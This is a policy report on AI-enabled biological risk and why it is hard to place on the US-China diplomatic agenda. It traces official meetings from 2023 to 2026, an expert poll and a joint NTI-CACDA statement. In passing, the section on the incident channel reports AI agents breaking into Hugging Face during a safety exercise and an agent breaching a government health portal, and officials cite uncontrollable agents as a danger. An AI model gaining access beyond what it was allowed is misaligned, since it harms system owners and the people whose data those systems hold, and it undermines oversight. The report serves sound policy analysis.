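# Why AI and biosecurity are hard to place on the US-China diplomatic agenda

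## AI, biological risk and the forms that US-China talks take

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) systems help someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or toxin, on purpose or by accident. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. Experts from the two countries, meeting unofficially, have identified biological risk as a danger worth working on together, but it has not appeared in public accounts of the official talks so far.

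### Two kinds of AI system

General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text, including biology papers, and answer questions in ordinary language. Newer versions also work as agents, carrying out a chain of steps on the user's behalf. Such a model could contribute to a biological threat roughly as a patient tutor could, by explaining things, helping with planning and giving advice when something goes wrong. In June 2025 more than 50 people from universities, industry and government met in Washington to discuss the subject. According to the organisers' account, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several participants thought that these models may lower the barriers to biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and so increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous.

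Biological design tools are narrower than chatbots. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes the two by the design tools' training on biological data and by their output, which may be a DNA or RNA sequence instead of a paragraph. A novice would get little from such a tool because he would not know what to ask for or what to do with the answer, so the worry is about people who already have the training. Some participants in the Washington meeting said that design tools may "raise the ceiling" on what sophisticated actors can do, partly by shortening the cycle of trial and error.

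How close that is remains uncertain. The host of the RAND podcast mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. Jack Goldsmith, a governance specialist, argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the danger is neglected, but he concedes that design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens that threaten people at scale.

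The difference between the two kinds of system matters a good deal to diplomats. Two rival governments can both want to keep amateurs such as terrorists and criminals from getting help, but systems that help experts also help state laboratories, including the other side's, which makes them a much less comfortable subject. In practice the distinction is less clear. The Washington participants pointed to workflows that chain several tools together, and a language model at the start of such a chain might let someone use a design tool they could not have used alone.

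Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources, such as the internet. If a chatbot gives a user an explanation he could easily have found in a library, the uplift is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. Uplift is hard to measure because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and struggle to write down, so a user can fail even when the model's answer is correct. Tests also go out of date quickly. One participant in Washington observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had used models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warns against confidence in either direction, since impressive output does not prove real-world capability and today's bottlenecks may not last.

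### Dual use, open weights and a treaty without inspectors

Much of modern biology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and so is the AI used in it. Guerra hopes that the same AI systems that worry her will speed up drug discovery and bring cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dual use also makes a rival's intentions hard to judge because, as Goldsmith notes, a weapons programme can hide behind ordinary pharmaceutical and medical research. Such a programme is harder to identify than a missile silo, which satellites can photograph, because a photograph of a laboratory does not show what its staff intend to do with their results.

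An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. These are the numbers the model acquired in training. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if necessary. It loses most of that control once it publishes the weights, because it can't control copies on other people's computers. Goldsmith sees this as a reason for cooperation, since the risks from open models fall on every country, whoever released them. Former US diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing's critics in Washington complain about the spread of open-weight models, along with China's record on cyber and trade commitments.

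A dangerous biological design can cause harm only after someone turns it into physical material, and many laboratories order custom DNA and RNA from commercial makers. In synthesis screening, those makers check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Screening happens at the same point whichever AI model the customer used, which is one reason the Washington participants counted it among the most practical defences.

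The main treaty on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but leaves peaceful research lawful. The United States and China both belong to it. The treaty came into force in 1975 without an inspection body, and later negotiations to add inspections failed, so a member that suspects another of cheating has no routine way to check. Goldsmith adds that the convention is based on an old picture of the threat, in which states run weapons programmes through long and complicated supply chains. That picture does not fit a small group using a downloaded AI model.

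### Official talks, unofficial talks and what the public learns

Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, takes place between representatives of the two governments. The May 2024 meeting in Geneva was one example. A senior official of the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the US delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. Participants in these meetings speak carefully because what they say commits their governments, or at least reveals something about them.

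Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together experts outside government, who often report back to officials. (Track 1.5 dialogue also includes some officials.) Participants can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West.

One unofficial dialogue dealt directly with biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse of biology. In November 2025, American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing to discuss it. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published the resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*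 (2026). Its recommendations are fairly specific but not binding. The two organisations call for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing bioscience and for joint assessment of the risks where AI meets the life sciences. They also want countries to make synthesis screening mandatory, and experts from different countries to write common standards for overseeing dual-use research.

Chinese scholars have raised the subject in their publications too. In the days around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields in which AI could give non-state actors the power to attack. The newsletter that translated her, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, cautions that such essays are not government policy, though they help shape the debate inside China.

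The public learns about official talks largely from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting, and the two sides' versions may differ. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", meaning "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares this with the Chinese version, which said the two countries could also "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

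Official readouts of talks leave things out. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Likewise, if biology is missing from the public record, the two sides may still have discussed it.

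### How a subject reaches an official agenda

Neither government publishes a procedure for this. The history of the AI talks, though, gives a fair idea of what it takes.

US-China talks on AI start with the leaders. The Geneva talks followed from an agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, and the 2026 dialogue came out of Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. Weeks before the visit, the two governments were reportedly still weighing whether to put AI on the summit agenda, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Kimmel describes public signals from leaders as "top-cover" for officials, who need to know that their presidents want the conversation before they speak frankly with a rival.

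Each government also has to put someone in charge of the dialogue. On the American side that person is Bessent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes his role more to his running the trade negotiations, from which the dialogue grew, than to the Treasury's knowledge of AI. Two months after the Beijing summit, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. The choice of lead department also affects what the talks cover. Asia Society expects that choice to show how each government understands the problem. A finance ministry will think first of banks and hackers and an arms control bureau of weapons, while a subject that falls between departments has nobody to propose it.

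The two sides must also agree on a scope. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise them to discuss only technical dangers that both recognise, such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls and access to American models. Biological misuse would fit within that scope. But a scope that one government considers neutral may not seem neutral to the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, another of the scholars whom AI Safety in China translated, favours exchanges on incident reporting and on methods for testing models, but says that China would not accept risk-assessment rules defined by the United States alone. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting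 Chinese technology from foreign threats more than protecting users.

Lastly, governments want something to announce at a summit, so an item can reach the agenda well before anyone has worked out what it means. Kimmel, who has attended such negotiations, lists the wish for a deliverable in an otherwise contentious document as one reason governments agree to talk. In September 2026 the deliverable was a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents. Commentators compared it to the Cold War's red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it.

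### The missing word

By these standards biology seems a natural candidate, because both governments have already expressed concern about the misuse of AI. During the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, David Lawder reported for Reuters. Chinese official language is less specific. The September readout refers to "misuse and abuse" without specifying by whom, at least in the passage that War on the Rocks quotes. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025, lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical domains. According to Asia Society, both governments have flagged these dangers in official documents.

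Public accounts of what the US and Chinese governments say to each other about AI do not mention biological risk. On 10 November 2026, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the dialogue to bring an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, along with the incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, mentions no biological item. The same newspaper's preview of the Shenzhen meeting, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, does mention bioweapons, but as the reporter's example of a shared risk, not as a quotation from either government. After the meeting, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke of "security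 risks associated with AI" and of human control.

Broad phrases such as "misuse" and "security risks" could easily include biology, and an exchange on how to test models before release might well cover biological tests. Officials on one or both sides may also have kept the subject out. The public record does not show which happened. Both governments list biological misuse among the dangers of AI, but neither has yet said publicly that the two are discussing it.

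## What the two governments have discussed about AI since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or their envoys discussed AI at at least seven meetings. The two governments usually described the dangers in broad terms, such as safety, misuse and human control. Biological weapons do not appear in the reported readouts. In September 2026, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, publicly named biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors as one of the AI dangers on which he wanted the two countries to agree.

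### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi discussed AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as the first high-level conversation between the two countries about the technology's dangers. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The article dates from May 2026, when such a channel was back in the news, which may have affected what its sources recalled. Still, the idea of a hotline seems to predate the announcement of one by almost three years.

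The practical result of Woodside was an agreement to hold talks between officials, who met behind closed doors in Geneva the following May. The two governments then gave very different accounts of the meeting, both of which Keaten and Chan reported for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. A spokesperson for the National Security Council called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management. The Americans had also raised "the misuse of AI", by China among others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI.

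The two governments have used the word "misuse" to mean different things. In Geneva, the Americans applied it partly to the Chinese government itself, as an accusation, which gives little reason to think that the delegations discussed terrorists and pathogens. In September 2026, the Chinese government used it for something that the two countries could prevent together.

Four unnamed people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account than "candid and constructive" suggests. They said the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to American export controls. Their account reflects American disappointment, but it is consistent with what Beijing said in public. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see a trap in any American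 proposal to limit a capability.

No second round followed the Geneva talks, which had begun only months before Biden's party lost the presidential election. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem very interested. This is one administration's account of its successor. It covers only the period after the election and does not explain why the Biden administration held no second round in the eight months it had left after Geneva.

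### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The two presidents did manage a short statement about nuclear weapons in those months. They met for about two hours in Lima, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that China's official summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, so the two governments' summaries, unusually, matched on this subject.

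In the White House's wording, the commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to it while using AI to interpret satellite images or radar signals, provided that a person made the final choice. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes it more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, a term that normally covers the whole system through which leaders receive warnings, consult and send orders. The commitment also includes no means of checking compliance.

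The one concrete result of the Biden-era AI diplomacy, on nuclear decision-making, probably came from the leaders' own meeting rather than the AI dialogue. According to Asia Financial, observers did not believe that the Geneva talks had touched on the subject. Washington had already been pressing Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms. Official talks on those had briefly resumed and then stalled, while the Pentagon expected China to go from about 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030.

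Sullivan later called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. At the time, it was not clear whether further talks or action would follow. Neither the sentence on nuclear weapons nor the one on military AI mentions biological or chemical weapons.

### Beijing, May 2026

The next agreement on AI came eighteen months later, under a different American president. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two governments returned to the subject because both were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. They feared it could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. On the Sunday before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication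 channel on AI, like those it already had with China in other sensitive areas. The official added that nobody had yet decided what form it would take or how formal it would be.

Bessent announced the protocol to CNBC on 14 May, during the visit. Semafor quoted him as saying it was meant to set out best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that, in the same interview, he said the United States wanted as much innovation as possible with the highest level of safety, and that China was willing to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. He did not think there would have been any talks if China had been leading. He planned to put "US best practices, US values" into the arrangements and then offer them to the rest of the world.

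The officials who spoke of "non-state actors" in May 2026 were thinking mainly of hackers, though the phrase could also include someone trying to make a biological weapon. AsiaOne reports that they were concerned criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. Nothing in the reported interview extends the protocol to biology, but a rule that kept a powerful model away from criminals would presumably also keep it from those who wanted to make biological weapons.

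The Chinese government confirmed much less than the American account, which suggested that the two countries were about to set rules together. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published on 19 May, reported foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments. He spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol, guardrails or non-state actors.

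Bessent also had little support for the idea at home. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times just before the summit that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. Semafor found that the disagreement did not follow party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a channel but wanted to see the details first, while others feared that a dialogue would backfire.

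### New York, September 2026

By the next round, Bessent was describing a different problem from the one he had described in May. At a press conference at the start of September, he said that the two presidents would discuss AI later that month and that more guardrails were needed to stop non-state actors from building their own models, as Fortune (2026) reported. To keep criminals from getting hold of an existing model, a company has to protect its servers and watch its customers, but to stop them from building one, governments would have to think about who can obtain computing power and about the open-weight models a group might start from.

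Bessent told Axios in a statement on 16 September that the United States was willing to discuss "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", and that the talks would cover "both open and closed weight models". People familiar with the plans also told Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) that the agenda would stay flexible. This wider scope was potentially useful for addressing biological misuse, but Bessent did not specify in his statement which risks he meant.

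Neither government wanted to discuss slowing AI down. The Trump administration had rejected the American companies' calls for a slower pace, citing the race with China. According to Curi and Caputo, the Chinese foreign ministry had also objected to those calls that week and warned against "fear-mongering". That left accidents and misuse by third parties as the most obvious subjects to discuss.

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. The public accounts were mostly about trade. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about economic consultations until its last sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

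Bessent also told reporters that evening that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", though he did not list the threats then. He thought it important for the world's two leading AI powers to become more transparent to each other.

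### Bessent names biological weapons

Bessent listed AI dangers in an interview between the New York talks and the Washington summit. Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek report that draws on CNBC, gives his account of a 12-hour meeting with He Lifeng. Bessent said the two men had formalized the AI talks and considered a channel for future incidents. He wanted both sides to be able to agree on the most important dangers from AI. His three examples were agents that escape control, non-state actors in cyberspace, and non-state actors involved with biological weapons.

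Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* has a similar list, probably from the same interview. In this version, Bessent says future discussions could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

The American official responsible for the dialogue has said publicly that it should cover biological weapons, so American unwillingness to mention them cannot fully explain their absence from the readouts. He raised the subject in its least awkward form, speaking of non-state actors and so avoiding the suggestion that either government might use AI in its own weapons programme.

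In both reports, however, Bessent is only describing what he would like the two sides to agree on or discuss. He does not claim that they have agreed, and it is unclear from the reports whether he went through the list with He Lifeng or only with his interviewer. He was also giving an example in a television interview, which commits officials to very little. They take more care over the wording of a readout because the other government will read it closely.

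Bessent's later comments to the press are the only public evidence that anyone on the American side was thinking about biology.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The two presidents met at the White House later that week. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both of them on AI, though neither named a particular danger. Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep it "always under human control".

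The White House fact sheet, released late on Friday 25 September, named the new dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The fact sheet, as reported in the press, did not include Bessent's three examples. It scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. The word "next" suggests that the White House already counted the New York talks as part of the dialogue.

China's public statements were again more general. When a reporter asked about the dialogue on 28 September, Guo called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology. He said China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The Yeni Şafak article that reports these remarks also includes Bessent's list, but it quotes nothing from Guo about biological weapons, cyber weapons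 or uncontrollable agents. China may well accept these subjects, and its readout did mention preventing misuse together, but it has not publicly adopted the American examples.

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have announced. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, several experts discussed what it might be for. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides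 to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance should reach both leaders quickly.

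A biological attack planned with the help of AI would belong to Sisson's second kind, but it would be hard to fit into a channel designed around the other examples. When an agent breaks into a computer system or a hospital loses its network, there is an event to report and often a log of what happened. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen produces no such event. The company might notice a suspicious conversation, but it would not know whether the person could act on the answer. If an outbreak followed, investigators might not learn for a long time that AI had played any part. The two governments would therefore have to decide whether a suspicious attempt counts as an incident or only actual harm does.

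Triolo pointed out that the two countries have a lot to do before they reach that stage. Each would first need a domestic system that requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the arrangement. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

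Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the two governments could achieve much more than the modest results of the Washington summit, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He did think talks could help each government understand the risks.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

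On 10 November Bessent set out his expectations for the next meeting in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Most of what he said about cooperation concerned trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the text released by the Treasury, describes the new boards for trade and investment alongside the AI dialogue. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and, as The Straits Times quoted him, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He spoke of exchanging testing practices and of a future need "to engage in new areas of risk management". Those areas could include biology, but in the reported passages he did not repeat the explicit reference to it that he had made seven weeks earlier.

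Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main news about AI was an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement recorded the agreement, so Bessent's exact words to CNBC matter. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

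These are three different commitments. The first would apply to a drone choosing a single target, and the last might apply only to the order that starts a campaign. In 2024 the White House published its wording and China's summary echoed it, but in 2026 the only account was Bessent's recollection. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

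In Xinhua's version, which Rediff reprinted, Xi's words are close to what he had said in Washington and do not refer specifically to military decisions, so that version does not settle the matter.

Trump's descriptions went further than Bessent's. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes him announcing "joint guardrails" and telling a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. The Epoch Times asked the White House for details of the agreement but had received no reply by publication. At the APEC summit that week, according to VOA, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". It is unclear what moderate joint regulations would look like given that opposition, or whether they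 would cover biology.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent also describes a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals. His only reported comment on the AI discussion is that it was robust.

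It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its own session in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the meeting there would advance the dialogue, but reports from A News, VOA and The Straits Times do not describe separate talks or any exchange of testing practices. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither chemical weapons nor the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) appears in the accounts of any of these meetings. Biological weapons appear in connection with one of these meetings.

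| Meeting | AI subjects named in public | Biology named? |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Dangers of AI; an emergency channel; talks between officials | Not in press accounts |
| Geneva, May 2024 | US: safety, risk management, misuse by China and others. China: "restrictions and pressure" | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | No |
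| Beijing, May 2026 | US: keeping powerful models from non-state actors. China: a dialogue on AI between the governments | No |
| New York, September 2026 | US: incident notification, "common threats". China: "AI-related issues" | Not in Xinhua's report; yes in Bessent's interview afterwards |
| Washington, September 2026 | US: "risks and benefits", incident channel. China: "misuse and abuse", human control | Not in the reported readouts |
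| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US: humans in military decisions, "joint guardrails". China: security risks, human control | No |

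## The case for putting biological risk near the top of the agenda

People outside government proposed biological weapons as a subject for US-China talks on AI well before Bessent mentioned them in September 2026. Before the 2024 Geneva meeting, Heslop and Keep, in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, advised the two governments to begin with AI systems that could help build biological and chemical weapons, since neither wants terrorist groups to have them. Experts from both countries have since developed the argument, and some have signed joint recommendations. They make a strong case that the subject is important, but they have weaker evidence that the two governments could make progress on it, because most of that evidence comes from people who do not speak for either government.

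### A danger that crosses borders

A contagious disease does not stay in the country where an attacker releases it. COVID-19 spread around the world within months, and an engineered pathogen might do the same, so neither government could count on an outbreak harming only its rival. AI models cross borders even more easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that someone can misuse a model built in either San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

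Each country's safety therefore depends partly on the other's rules. Kyle Chan, writing in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. If American companies blocked dangerous questions about biology but Chinese companies answered them, a terrorist could use a Chinese model, and the American restrictions would do little to protect Americans. Strict Chinese rules would be just as easy to get around if American companies had weaker restrictions.

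The contagion argument is strongest for diseases that spread easily from person to person. Anthrax rarely does, and toxins do not spread at all, so an attack with either would mostly hurt the country attacked. For those weapons, the case for cooperation depends more on the fact that neither government gains from terrorists having them. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the same Brookings collection, thinks this makes the subject easier than most, because the two countries would only have to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from third parties, not restrain their own AI development.

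Zheng compares the problem with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments did that by controlling the materials, making each state responsible for the companies and people within its borders, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He warns against copying this system because AI is cheap, widely available and largely controlled by companies. The shared norm is probably the easiest part to adopt, since two governments can condemn bioterrorism without controlling who has access to AI.

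Rivals can also cooperate against criminals in practice. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries had achieved good results against drugs and telecommunications fraud and could do more. Chan also mentions earlier cooperation on terrorism and cybercrime, though he calls it limited. Police in those fields usually have suspects, victims or seized goods to work with. On AI and biology, the two governments would have much less to investigate and would mostly exchange warnings.

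American advocates also have a more self-interested argument. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' view that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it shares.

Advocates add that specialists can discuss biological misuse as a technical problem. American and Chinese engineers could compare how they test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even while their governments disagree over trade or Taiwan. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, suggest exchanging red-teaming methods, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for biological and chemical weapons. They point out that the United States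 and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on satellite monitoring and techniques for inspecting each other's weapons sites, although they admit the comparison is imperfect.

However, security concerns would limit what the two sides could share in technical talks about biology. To test a model properly, an evaluator has to know which answers would be dangerous, so a detailed account of the test could itself help someone do harm. The two sides could safely compare how they organise tests, who carries them out and what happens when a model fails, but they would have more trouble sharing the test questions.

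On the day of the Washington summit, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* said that if the AI companies' reports were correct, it was imperative for the two presidents to start work on AI and bioweapons immediately. The condition matters because the subject would have a weaker claim to a place ahead of cyberattacks or nuclear risk if AI added little to the danger, even though the shared interest would remain.

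### Kimmel's poll of thirteen experts

In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a fellow of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tried to find out which subjects stood a chance in official talks. Kimmel polled seven former US government officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety.

Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some topics from an earlier paper by Siddiqui and colleagues on promising subjects for US-China dialogues, and others from coverage of the dialogue announced in May.

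The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the internet runs. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

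Biology did much better when Kimmel combined feasibility with value. Two of the four leading topics concern biology directly. The broader one covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNe) threats that current or near-future AI models might make possible.

| Topic | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined? | Above 50% feasibility among former officials? |
|---|---|---|
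| CBRNe threats that AI models could enable | Yes | No |
| Biosecurity controls on AI models | Yes | No |
| Risks specific to non-state actors | Yes | No |
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using AI to repair open-source software | No | Yes |

A combined score can hide how likely talks on a topic are to succeed. If the ratings for value and feasibility are simply added, a topic with 5 for value and 2 for feasibility gets the same total as one with 3.5 for each, although talks on the first will probably fail and talks on the second might succeed. The ranking also seems to pool the former officials with the Track 2 participants, whose optimism would then have helped to raise the biological topics. Kimmel concludes that the panel's answers suggest a focus on CBRNe risks. That is a fair reading of the combined scores, but the former officials' feasibility ratings give it less support.

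Those officials put the chance of meaningful progress at 50% or below for ten of the twelve topics, so they seem to have been pessimistic about US-China dialogue in general rather than biology in particular. Kimmel gives examples they may have had in mind, such as China's suspension of talks on military matters, law enforcement and even climate change after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Meaningful progress is also a higher standard than whether the two governments could discuss a subject at all.

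With only thirteen participants, the exact order of the topics means little. In a group of seven, changing one person's rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel also found the participants through his own professional contacts and, for the Track 2 group, through referrals, so they do not represent all negotiators or all AI safety experts. Three of the four leading topics also overlap. Someone worried about terrorists with pathogens would probably give high ratings to CBRNe threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors, so the three high ratings together are weaker evidence than they appear.

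The poll is more useful as a record of informed opinion. It shows that people can agree on the danger and still disagree on the diplomacy. In this small sample, those who had dealt directly with Chinese officials were less hopeful. But all seven respondents were American, and no serving Chinese official was there to confirm or correct their expectations of the Chinese government.

### What NTI and CACDA agreed

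The joint statement that followed the November 2025 meeting in Beijing is better evidence of Chinese views, because a Chinese organisation put its name to it. The dialogue's two chairs signed it: Jaime Yassif, then vice president for global biological policy and programs at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. NTI said the discussions had shown "significant agreement on the nature of the biosecurity risks facing both countries".

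The statement contains seven calls, including those on non-state actors, joint risk assessment, synthesis screening and dual-use research. The two organisations also want investment in technical guardrails against the misuse of AI tools for biology, and exchanges and joint training for younger biosecurity specialists.

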